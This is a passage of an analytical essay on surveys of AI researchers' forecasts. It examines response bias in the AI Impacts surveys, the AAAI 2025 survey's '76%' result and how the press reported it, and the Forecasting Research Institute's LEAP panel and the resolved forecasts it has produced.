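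The explosion answers may also be stable because few respondents have thought about them much. Asked about one strange event that follows another, people may pick a small number for two years and a large one for thirty, whatever year the survey is run. One reason to take this seriously is an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and her co-authors cite. College graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI, and their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. The effect may be much weaker on AI researchers, who are more used to numbers and to the subject. Still, the median for vastly better machines within two years might not have stayed at 10% if the survey had included the odds of other unlikely events.

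Even if the survey answers are taken at face value, researchers could hold steady views on what follows HLMI and still expect an explosion sooner, because their forecasts for HLMI itself have moved earlier. A respondent in 2022 whose views matched the published figures would have given HLMI an even chance by 2060 and vastly better machines a 60% chance within thirty years of HLMI, and so at least a 30% chance of both by 2090. With the 2023 figures, the same calculation gives at least 30% by 2077, thirteen years earlier.

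## The AI Impacts surveys: who answered and whom they represent

About one in five invited researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016, and about one in ten did in 2024. Whether their forecasts represent those of AI researchers in general depends on whom AI Impacts invited and on whether those who didn't answer think differently from those who did.

### The invitation list

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who published in the previous year at a leading venue for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In 2016 and 2022, the venues were two conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. Since 2023, they have also included the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

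| Survey | Source of names | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Two conferences, random half of authors | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the next two from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio. The number of invitations in 2022 is an estimate from the response rate. The 2023 figure excludes 1,607 addresses that failed. If the 2024 list contains a similar share of failed addresses, the comparable response rate for 2024 is about 11%.

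AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 answers from 2024, because the other 472 came from people it had invited by mistake. Dividing 1,580 by all 19,874 invitations gives a response rate of 8%, but this is too low, since many of the people who never replied must also have been invited by mistake. If such mistakes made up the same 23% of the whole list, about 15,300 invitations went to the right people, and the response rate is again 10%. The team found the 2023 addresses by a similar search, so that sample may also include some people who did not belong in it.

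In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, one participant doubted that so broad a group were all experts. Another replied that the survey was meant to cover machine-learning researchers, whether or not they had special knowledge of risk. That seems the right defence, but it also limits the results to showing what researchers think, and few of them have studied forecasting.

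Critics have also objected to the choice of venues. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main AI ethics conferences. Grace and her colleagues told the magazine that they had widened the list of venues to represent the field better, but this does not answer her point. The omission probably makes little difference to the forecasts, because the two conferences are small and the survey's list has about 20,000 people, but it matters for judging how the field ranks present harms against future ones.

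Grace and her co-authors checked in two ways whether the choice of venues affects the forecast date for HLMI. They compared the 2016 results with those of computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had asked a broader range of specialists an almost identical question. His median 50% year was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. For the 2023 survey, they compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those from the four new venues. The two groups' 50% years differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation of labor. The new venues therefore account for almost none of the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

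### How far a 10% response rate can distort a result

Suppose a pollster invites 10,000 researchers and 1,000 answer, of whom 500 think an intelligence explosion is likely. The true share among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 9,000 agree, to 95%, if all of them do. If 6,000 had answered and split evenly, the range would be 30% to 70%.

The people who didn't respond almost certainly don't all agree, so these limits are too pessimistic. A more realistic worry is that people who take the idea seriously are more likely to answer. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 think an intelligence explosion is likely and 12.5% of them reply, while only 8.3% of the other 6,000 do. The pollster then receives about 500 answers from each group and reports 50%, although the true figure is 40%.

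The general rule is simple if one works with odds, the share who agree divided by the share who don't. If believers are k times as likely to reply as sceptics, then

true odds = reported odds / k

| k | True share when the survey reports 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |

The response rate does not appear in the formula, so a survey that only 10% of people answer still gives the right result if both sides reply equally often. With k at 1.5, the result is off by ten points even if half of them answer.

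The surveys give some idea of which values of k are realistic. The largest difference that Grace and her co-authors measured between people who answered in 2023 and people who did not was for industry staff, who were only 61% as common among those who answered. That corresponds to a k of about 1.6. If opinion about an explosion affected people's willingness to answer as strongly as working in industry did, the true share who rated the argument for an explosion about even or better in 2023 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, compared with 53% of those who answered, so it might not be a majority. For the true share to be as low as 20%, people open to the argument would have to be about four and a half times as likely to reply as those who reject it, which is a much larger difference than any the survey team measured.

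### How AI Impacts looked for bias

Grace and her colleagues tried to stop people's opinions from influencing whether they replied. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says she tried different logos on the 2022 invitation, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and sometimes used none. Each combination drew answers from 8–9% of recipients before any reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

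Payment should also help, because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. In 2023 the team offered $50 to a pilot group of about a thousand people and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money answered substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The median respondent took 16 minutes, so $50 was generous pay for a student but probably mattered much less to a senior researcher at a large company. The offer may therefore have increased responses more in some groups than in others.

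The team then measured the remaining bias by comparing public information about people who had answered and people who had not. For 2016 they compared 406 respondents with 399 random non-respondents. (The 406 presumably include some people whose answers the team did not use.) Grace and her co-authors call the differences small, but some are not. Non-respondents had 65% more citations on average. They had also spent 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6 for respondents, a difference that chance would almost never produce. In 2023 a similar comparison of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents found that people with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the overall rate and people from Asia at 84%. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

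Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't respond when strangers email her to ask for more work, and she guessed that junior people would be more likely to reply. The comparisons support her guess, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the forecast HLMI date in 2016 or 2023, which makes the difference in response less important.

Comparing respondents with non-respondents can reveal bias only if it shows up in their public profiles. Suppose two professors are the same age, work at similar universities and have the same number of citations. One thinks the singularity is nonsense and deletes the email, while the other finds it fascinating and replies. The team would see no difference between their profiles, and so no sign of bias.

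To test for differences in interest, the team asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the subject. In 2023, only 7.6% had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive, and 10.3% to the social impact of machines smarter than humans. People who had thought little or very little about that impact gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the whole sample, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced the 5%. The check is weaker at detecting whether sceptics stayed away, because it covers only people who took part.

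It is less clear whether people who have thought more about the subject are more worried. An appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about social impacts gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Those percentages add up to about 1,000 people, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave such outcomes even a 10% chance. That leaves almost nobody among the hundreds who had thought a moderate amount, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The next table in the appendix also gives well-read and less well-read respondents the same median of 5%.

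Grace also notes in her FAQ that few people dropped out. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. She argues that if the questions had put sceptics off, more people would have quit on seeing them. This is reasonable, although people who had already started stood to gain $50 by finishing. Her argument does not apply to the 2022 survey, where only 73% reached the end.

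A further 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he read through the questions and declined because many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Many of the 492 probably just ran out of time. But if all of them had left for Dietterich's reason and rejected the argument for an intelligence explosion, counting them would lower from 53% to 45% the share who gave the argument about an even chance or better of being right.

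In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve of nearly 18,000 did, and two of them mentioned harm they thought such research might do, such as drawing attention away from present problems. Grace thinks objections of this kind might account for about a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many, and says the effect would be small even then. The arithmetic supports this if the other non-respondents hold the same views as the people who answered, which nobody has been able to check. A tenth of non-respondents is 9% of everyone invited, so even if all of them would have given answers below the present median, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile.

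### Differences between groups

The clearest difference in the surveys is by region. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asian universities gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those from North American universities gave 74 years. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. After adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, the typical North American forecast was still nearly three times as long as the Asian one. Each group probably had fewer than a hundred people. Many of the Asian graduates were also studying or working elsewhere by then, so the figures do not describe opinion in Asian laboratories.

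Asian and North American graduates agreed much more about concrete jobs. Asian graduates expected machines to be able to drive trucks in 10.2 years and North American graduates in 10.6. For surgeons the figures were 31 and 41 years. For the full automation of labor they were 104 and 169. The disagreement seems to grow as the event becomes more distant and vague, which fits the idea that respondents answer ill-defined questions based on their general attitude towards technology.

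The 2061 date for the whole 2016 sample therefore depended on its mix of regions, and a sample with more North American graduates would have produced a later date. In 2023 Asian graduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This gap looks smaller than the one in 2016, but the comparison group now includes Europeans, who had been closer to the Asian view than North Americans were. Because Asian graduates also answered less often, the published 2023 date should be slightly too late. They responded at 84% of the normal rate and made up about 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and reported a region. At the normal rate their share would be about 46%, which would make the average date less than a year earlier.

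Other differences are smaller:

- Academics and industry staff gave the same median chance, 5%, to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI. Industry staff gave slightly more to an extremely good one (12.75% against 10%).
- Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction. They were only about one in ten of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the totals much.
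- Of respondents with at least twenty years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

### Small numbers, leading questions and funders

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticised how people used the 2022 survey. Only 162 people had answered the question that produced its best-known result, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similar catastrophe.

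The low number alone is not a serious problem. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the 162 are a random sample of the 738 who took part, and a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% gave a chance of 10% or more. But random assignment doesn't ensure that the respondents resemble the five in six who never replied, and a headline about "half of AI researchers" covers both groups.

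The critics in Scientific American were more concerned with the questions AI Impacts asked. Dietterich objected that some of them require respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher believes. This affects two of the three questions about an intelligence explosion and, as with Müller and Bostrom's poll, makes some answers hard to interpret. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and the surveys do not ask for their reasons. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part, complained that the questions about extinction do not specify how it might happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

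Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers regard the risk to humanity's survival as a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In her FAQ she adds that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, which even rough guesses can refute. She accepts that the answers are unreliable as forecasts, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, since the question also covers a permanent loss of human power. Van Erven's complaint that the question gives no mechanism is valid, but adding one would create another problem, because a detailed story tends to make an event seem more likely.

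The surveys' funding is a separate concern. The 2016 team acknowledged support from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 survey, together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Effective altruism is a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were tired of letting it set the agenda.

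Grace sees little reason to please the funders, because money for this work has been easy to find and much of it goes to the respondents. She has also written an essay of counterarguments to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. The design of the surveys gives her some support, since an organisation that wanted alarming figures could have dropped the fixed-year timing questions, which produce later dates.

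The funders' interests are more likely to have influenced the choice of questions than the numbers. AI Impacts presented the case for an intelligence explosion without a case against it, which a team of sceptics would probably not have done. The page for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on the 2024 survey, links to a reanalysis of the 2023 results with open-source code, so anyone can check the calculations or combine the forecasts in another way. But no reanalysis can show how people would have answered questions AI Impacts did not ask, or what the non-respondents think.

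### The missing company researchers

The people who build the most advanced AI systems are probably the worst represented. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey believe it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues. Researchers who don't publish there are never invited, so payments and reminders can't help. Industry staff who did publish there also had a low response rate. In the 2016 survey, 21% of respondents worked in industry, but that figure doesn't separate the leading AI companies from the rest.

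The absence of company staff probably makes the surveys' forecast dates later, and their estimated chances of an intelligence explosion lower, than they would otherwise be. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. Staff also see systems months before the public does, which would tend to bring their dates forward in years of rapid progress. And their income depends on the technology's success, which may make optimism more comfortable. Early access would make their forecasts better informed, but self-selection and financial interest would only make them earlier, so including staff would not necessarily make the results more accurate.

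There is little direct evidence for this. Field and colleagues found company researchers less sceptical of explosive growth than academics, but they interviewed few people and did not choose them at random. When Grace and her co-authors compared respondents' backgrounds with their views on HLMI in the 2023 survey, they singled out differences only by gender and region, so working in industry apparently made no significant difference to when respondents expected it. But "industry" there includes people at chip makers, banks and start-ups, and if only a few worked at the leading AI companies, their views would have had little effect on the average. Public statements by company staff can't replace a sample, since nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree with them.

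The effect of missing such researchers depends on how many there are. Suppose they would all have given HLMI a 90% chance by the early 2040s. On a simple curve through the 2023 forecast, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, including them would bring the 50% year forward by about a year and a half if they make up 5% of the field, and by about six years, to 2041, if they make up 20%. The first shift is smaller than the effect of the question's wording, and the second is about half of the shift between 2022 and 2023.

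Staff at the leading companies have probably also become more underrepresented over time. If those companies published more freely in 2016 than in 2024, the earlier samples included more of their staff. If those staff also expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, the fall from 2061 to 2042 understates how far the field's expectations have moved towards earlier dates.

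## The AAAI survey of 2025 and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

AI Impacts asks researchers for dates and probabilities, and it reaches few people at the leading AI companies. Two projects that published results in 2025 worked differently. The AAAI asked its community whether the current way of building AI would lead to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, set up a panel that includes some company staff and surveys the same people each month.

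### What the AAAI asked

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then president of the AAAI, chose 24 experienced researchers for a new panel, which worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Its members included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI's sceptical panel of 2008–09; Etzioni and Russell, who had taken opposite sides over the 2016 poll; and Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts questionnaire. AAAI (2025) published the panel's report in March.

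Unlike in 2009, the society also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people answered, about 20% of them students. Of those who answered, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. 53% of the answers came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Rossi's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so the response rate can't be compared with AI Impacts' 10%.

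In the best-known result, from the chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, according to the panel's summary. Scaling up means training the same kind of system with more data and computing power.

The 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). If the share who chose AGI was between those two, the 76% comes from 147 to 261 people and has a margin of error of five to seven points, which still leaves a clear majority. Self-selection is the bigger worry, because people who choose to answer questions about AGI may hold stronger views on it than people who skip them. The panel warns of self-selection in the chapter on embodied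 AI.

Respondents were judging one route to AGI, and the 76% contains no date. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2045 and a 45% chance that somebody will find a missing idea that produces it by then. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2045 is

1 − (0.9 × 0.55) ≈ 0.5, or 50%.

A researcher could answer "very unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2045. The AAAI result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

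Other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Three quarters of those who answered the questions on embodied AI thought a body was important for the future of AI research. Neither opinion implies that AGI is impossible. The report's chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, says there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level performance or beyond.

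The finding doesn't show what respondents think about an intelligence explosion either. Someone among the 76% may think that today's methods will never reach AGI but still expect an explosion. They may expect these methods to produce systems good enough at programming and mathematics to help find one that does reach AGI, which would start the feedback loop. Someone outside the 76% may expect scaling to reach AGI but doubt that an explosion will follow, because a shortage of computing power would slow later progress.

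On another question, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% preferred the direct pursuit. These are preferences about what the field should do, and the majority could include both people who think AGI is a fantasy and people who think it is dangerous.

### How the press reported the 76%

Several headlines went further than the respondents had. Landymore's Futurism article, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, presented the finding as a verdict on the industry's spending. Live Science also used the phrase in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, and Gizmodo used a similar one in *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. But a method that is insufficient alone can still be part of the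 answer. Among those who answered on reasoning, 76.9% rated combining reasoning with machine learning as very important, so most of them wanted to add to current methods rather than abandon them.

Live Science also reported that the 76% had judged the scaling up of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the claim in the same way. The AAAI's phrase covers all current approaches. Anyone who doubts all of them should also doubt language models alone, so the narrower claim is probably true, but it could lead readers to believe, wrongly, that the researchers favored some other existing method.

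Fortune (2025) ran a report in which the news agency AFP contrasted the survey with predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AGI would arrive within a few years. AFP paired the 76% with LeCun's remark that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, and said that a majority of academics in the field seemed to agree with him. The figure does support his view of scaling, although 475 volunteers from one society are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. It is evidence against the companies' dates only if scaling is the only way to meet them.

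The answer reveals little about a person's wider views. Russell takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously, yet he told New Scientist, as TechSpot and Futurism both reported, that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed to him "misplaced".

AI systems have changed a great deal since the survey. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the AAAI published its report. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

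Respondents who expected progress to stall soon were wrong, but the AAAI had not asked about that. It is also debatable whether the new systems are scaled-up versions of the old ones. The panel's chapter on reasoning described "large reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, as a separate line of research meant to fix weaknesses in the earlier models. Respondents could therefore disagree about whether such systems are a current approach or the missing idea. Panel members discussed AGI again in a video in December 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), but the AAAI does not seem to have repeated the survey, so nobody knows how many of the 76% would give the same answer now.

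### An objection to asking for forecasts

Some social scientists prefer the AAAI's kind of question to a request for dates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that probabilities hide how unsure and divided scientists are. This objection is stronger against headlines about "2047" than against the surveys themselves, because AI Impacts publishes the individual answers, which show the disagreement.

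In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. About 7.6% began the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 completed forms. In response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named a risk to humanity's existence, while 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse and 8.8% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

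I don't think the answers support that conclusion. Each person could name only one worry, and someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2060 may be more worried about election fraud this year. The 3% is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts finding that about half of researchers give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar disaster. The answers do show that few researchers think first of a singularity, much as Rus told Achenbach in 2015.

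### Who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asks its experts almost entirely for forecasts, so that it can score their accuracy later. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, usually called LEAP, will run for three years under Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the institute's director of research. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) reported the first three rounds, or waves, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

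At its launch the panel had 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 were professors, most of them at top-20 institutions
- 76 people from the AI industry
- 68 economists
- 119 people who work on AI policy, at organisations such as the Brookings Institution and RAND

Between a quarter and a half of the experts are AI researchers, depending on how many of the industry group do research. Only 20 of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. AI Impacts mostly misses such people, but at 6% of the panel they can hardly move the panel's median. The same questions also go to 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

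A newspaper that writes "AI experts expect" above a LEAP result is therefore quoting a group in which economists and policy specialists outnumber computer scientists by more than two to one. The institute found that this made little difference. It compared the groups 408 times and found statistically significant differences in 32 cases, or 7.8%, where chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is small, and the comparisons are not independent. But a test on only 70 or 80 people can miss a real gap of several years, and the comparisons date from the first three waves, before the institute asked when AGI would arrive.

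Disagreement is larger within the groups than between them. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and the other half to differences between people. For example, the top quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs will make up at least 50% of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter forecast 10% or less. Karger and colleagues nevertheless report that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

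Because its panel is permanent, the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same people the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

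The rise came from a small part of the panel. Of these repeat participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. In 2026 the experts on average gave level 10 an 11% chance. Vinge compared his singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, so this is the panel's closest estimate of its probability.

### AGI as the panel will judge it

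The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute then asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does.

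The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will come to agree. If it does, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that agreement does not come this century. Treating the median answers as one person's beliefs gives a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of agreement by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the probability conditional on agreement this century must be 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The comparable 50% year is therefore about 2057, fifteen years later than AI Impacts' 2042.

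This is surprising, since the institute's AGI looks easier to build than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work and can cost more than the people it replaces, whereas HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The gap is probably partly due to who answered. The wording may also contribute, because AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore whether anyone adopts the technology and to assume that nothing disrupts science, while LEAP requires a product on sale and allows for wars and bans.

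The vote itself could also delay the date, because panelists have to forecast one another's votes as well as the technology, and they may expect other panelists to take several years to accept that AGI exists. Karger and his colleagues want questions with answers they can check. Nobody can directly check whether AGI exists, so a majority vote of informed people is a reasonable substitute. But the institute plans its waves only through 2028, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050. The vote is also a problem for panelists who expect AGI to end in catastrophe, since they may not expect the panel to survive long enough to vote.

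These complications should make little difference for most people. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will exist by 2050, a 90% chance that the majority will recognise it if it does, and a 5% chance that the majority will wrongly announce it if it doesn't. The panelist's answer should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, close to the 60% chance that AGI will exist. Another LEAP question about the panel's future opinions caused much more trouble.

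### The 23% that was not a probability

In the first waves, the institute described three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. This scenario is the closest thing to an intelligence explosion in the published results of those waves. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

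The institute had actually asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Readers on an online forum pointed out two errors in the published sentence. It left out "best match", although a world could resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two even if AI had produced no cure for cancer. It also presented a predicted share of votes as the probability of an event.

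The expected share of votes for "rapid" progress can differ widely from its probability, so panelists who disagree about the probability can give the same answer. If one panelist gives rapid progress a 5% chance but thinks the panel is easily impressed, they might expect 80% to vote "rapid" if rapid progress happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. Another panelist might give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 80% of the votes if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. That expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%.

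Even a panelist who understood the question had to know how the institute would score the answer. The institute penalised the square of the error, so the best answer was the average of the possible vote shares, as in these examples. If it had penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would have been the more likely share, 20% for one panelist and 4% for the other. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and at least one respondent later admitted misreading it. Many others probably answered a simpler question, the one whose answers the institute thought it was reporting.

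The institute corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design, arguing that a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored, unlike a private opinion. He also said the criticism had no large effect on the report's results because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. Both points are fair, but this was the question closest to what most readers wanted to know. The corrected sentence is accurate, but readers can't tell from it what the experts believe about rapid progress.

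Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less had no scenario to choose, and the list may have led others to see large advances as the cautious forecast. The institute has said it is testing how much the wording of its questions affects the answers.

### Forecasts about automated research

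The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI that improves AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute designed the wave around the argument that such improvements could cause an explosion of AI capabilities, but the forecasts it highlighted were about measurable things, such as test scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, and did not include the probability of an explosion.

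The panel's forecasts give some indirect evidence. If machines were about to take over AI research, the leading companies would probably become far more valuable per employee. The median expert expected value per employee to rise from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That growth, about 7% a year at first and 5% later, is healthy but not explosive. The median expert also expected the world's largest data centres to have 2.6 times as much capacity in 2030 as in 2024, a modest increase if computing power is the main limit on a research boom.

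In a bolder forecast, the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each have reported a valuation of $10 billion. Such companies would presumably depend on AI for most of their work. The typical panelist seems to expect a few tiny, highly valued firms in a fairly ordinary economy. However, investors' enthusiasm could produce the same valuations without any automated research.

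The institute had earlier tried a more direct approach with METR. METR (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, given several hypothetical developments. A sample of 18 hand-picked people can show which developments would change informed people's minds, but it can't represent the field.

### How the forecasts have fared

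RAND's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI prediction, because forecasters' accuracy can't be judged without them. Some of LEAP's forecasts have now resolved, and its experts have underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability.

| Measure | Experts' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
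| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems | Median of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time (METR) | Median of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 23% of experts expected saturation by the end of 2030 | Saturation of the hardest tier in September 2026 |

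The institute concluded from the programming result, which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" the progress of the best systems. A reader commented under the post that the set contains only 15 problems, which is a reason for caution. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so the jump in what AI models could collectively do was smaller than the difference in scores. Still, the experts had expected the jump to take five years. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests.

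Panelists gave the METR forecast when the best model managed 1.5 hours. METR published the new figure three days before the wave closed, so most panelists had probably already answered. The median expert also expected that in 2030 a model would first complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this measure was doubling every 4.2 months. Even at half that speed, a model would pass eight hours in spring 2027.

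The technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, had declared the test's hardest tier saturated. The Forecasting Research Institute may use slightly different terms when it scores the question. More than three quarters of the experts had expected the test to last beyond 2030, but its hardest tier lasted little more than a year after they began answering.

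This record is too young to read much into. Forecasts that were too cautious are proved wrong as soon as progress passes them, while any that were too optimistic about hiring, drugs or self-driving cars won't be proved wrong until their deadlines in 2030 or 2040. The errors so far also concern tests with clear right answers, where the AI Impacts respondents of 2016 had been too cautious as well.

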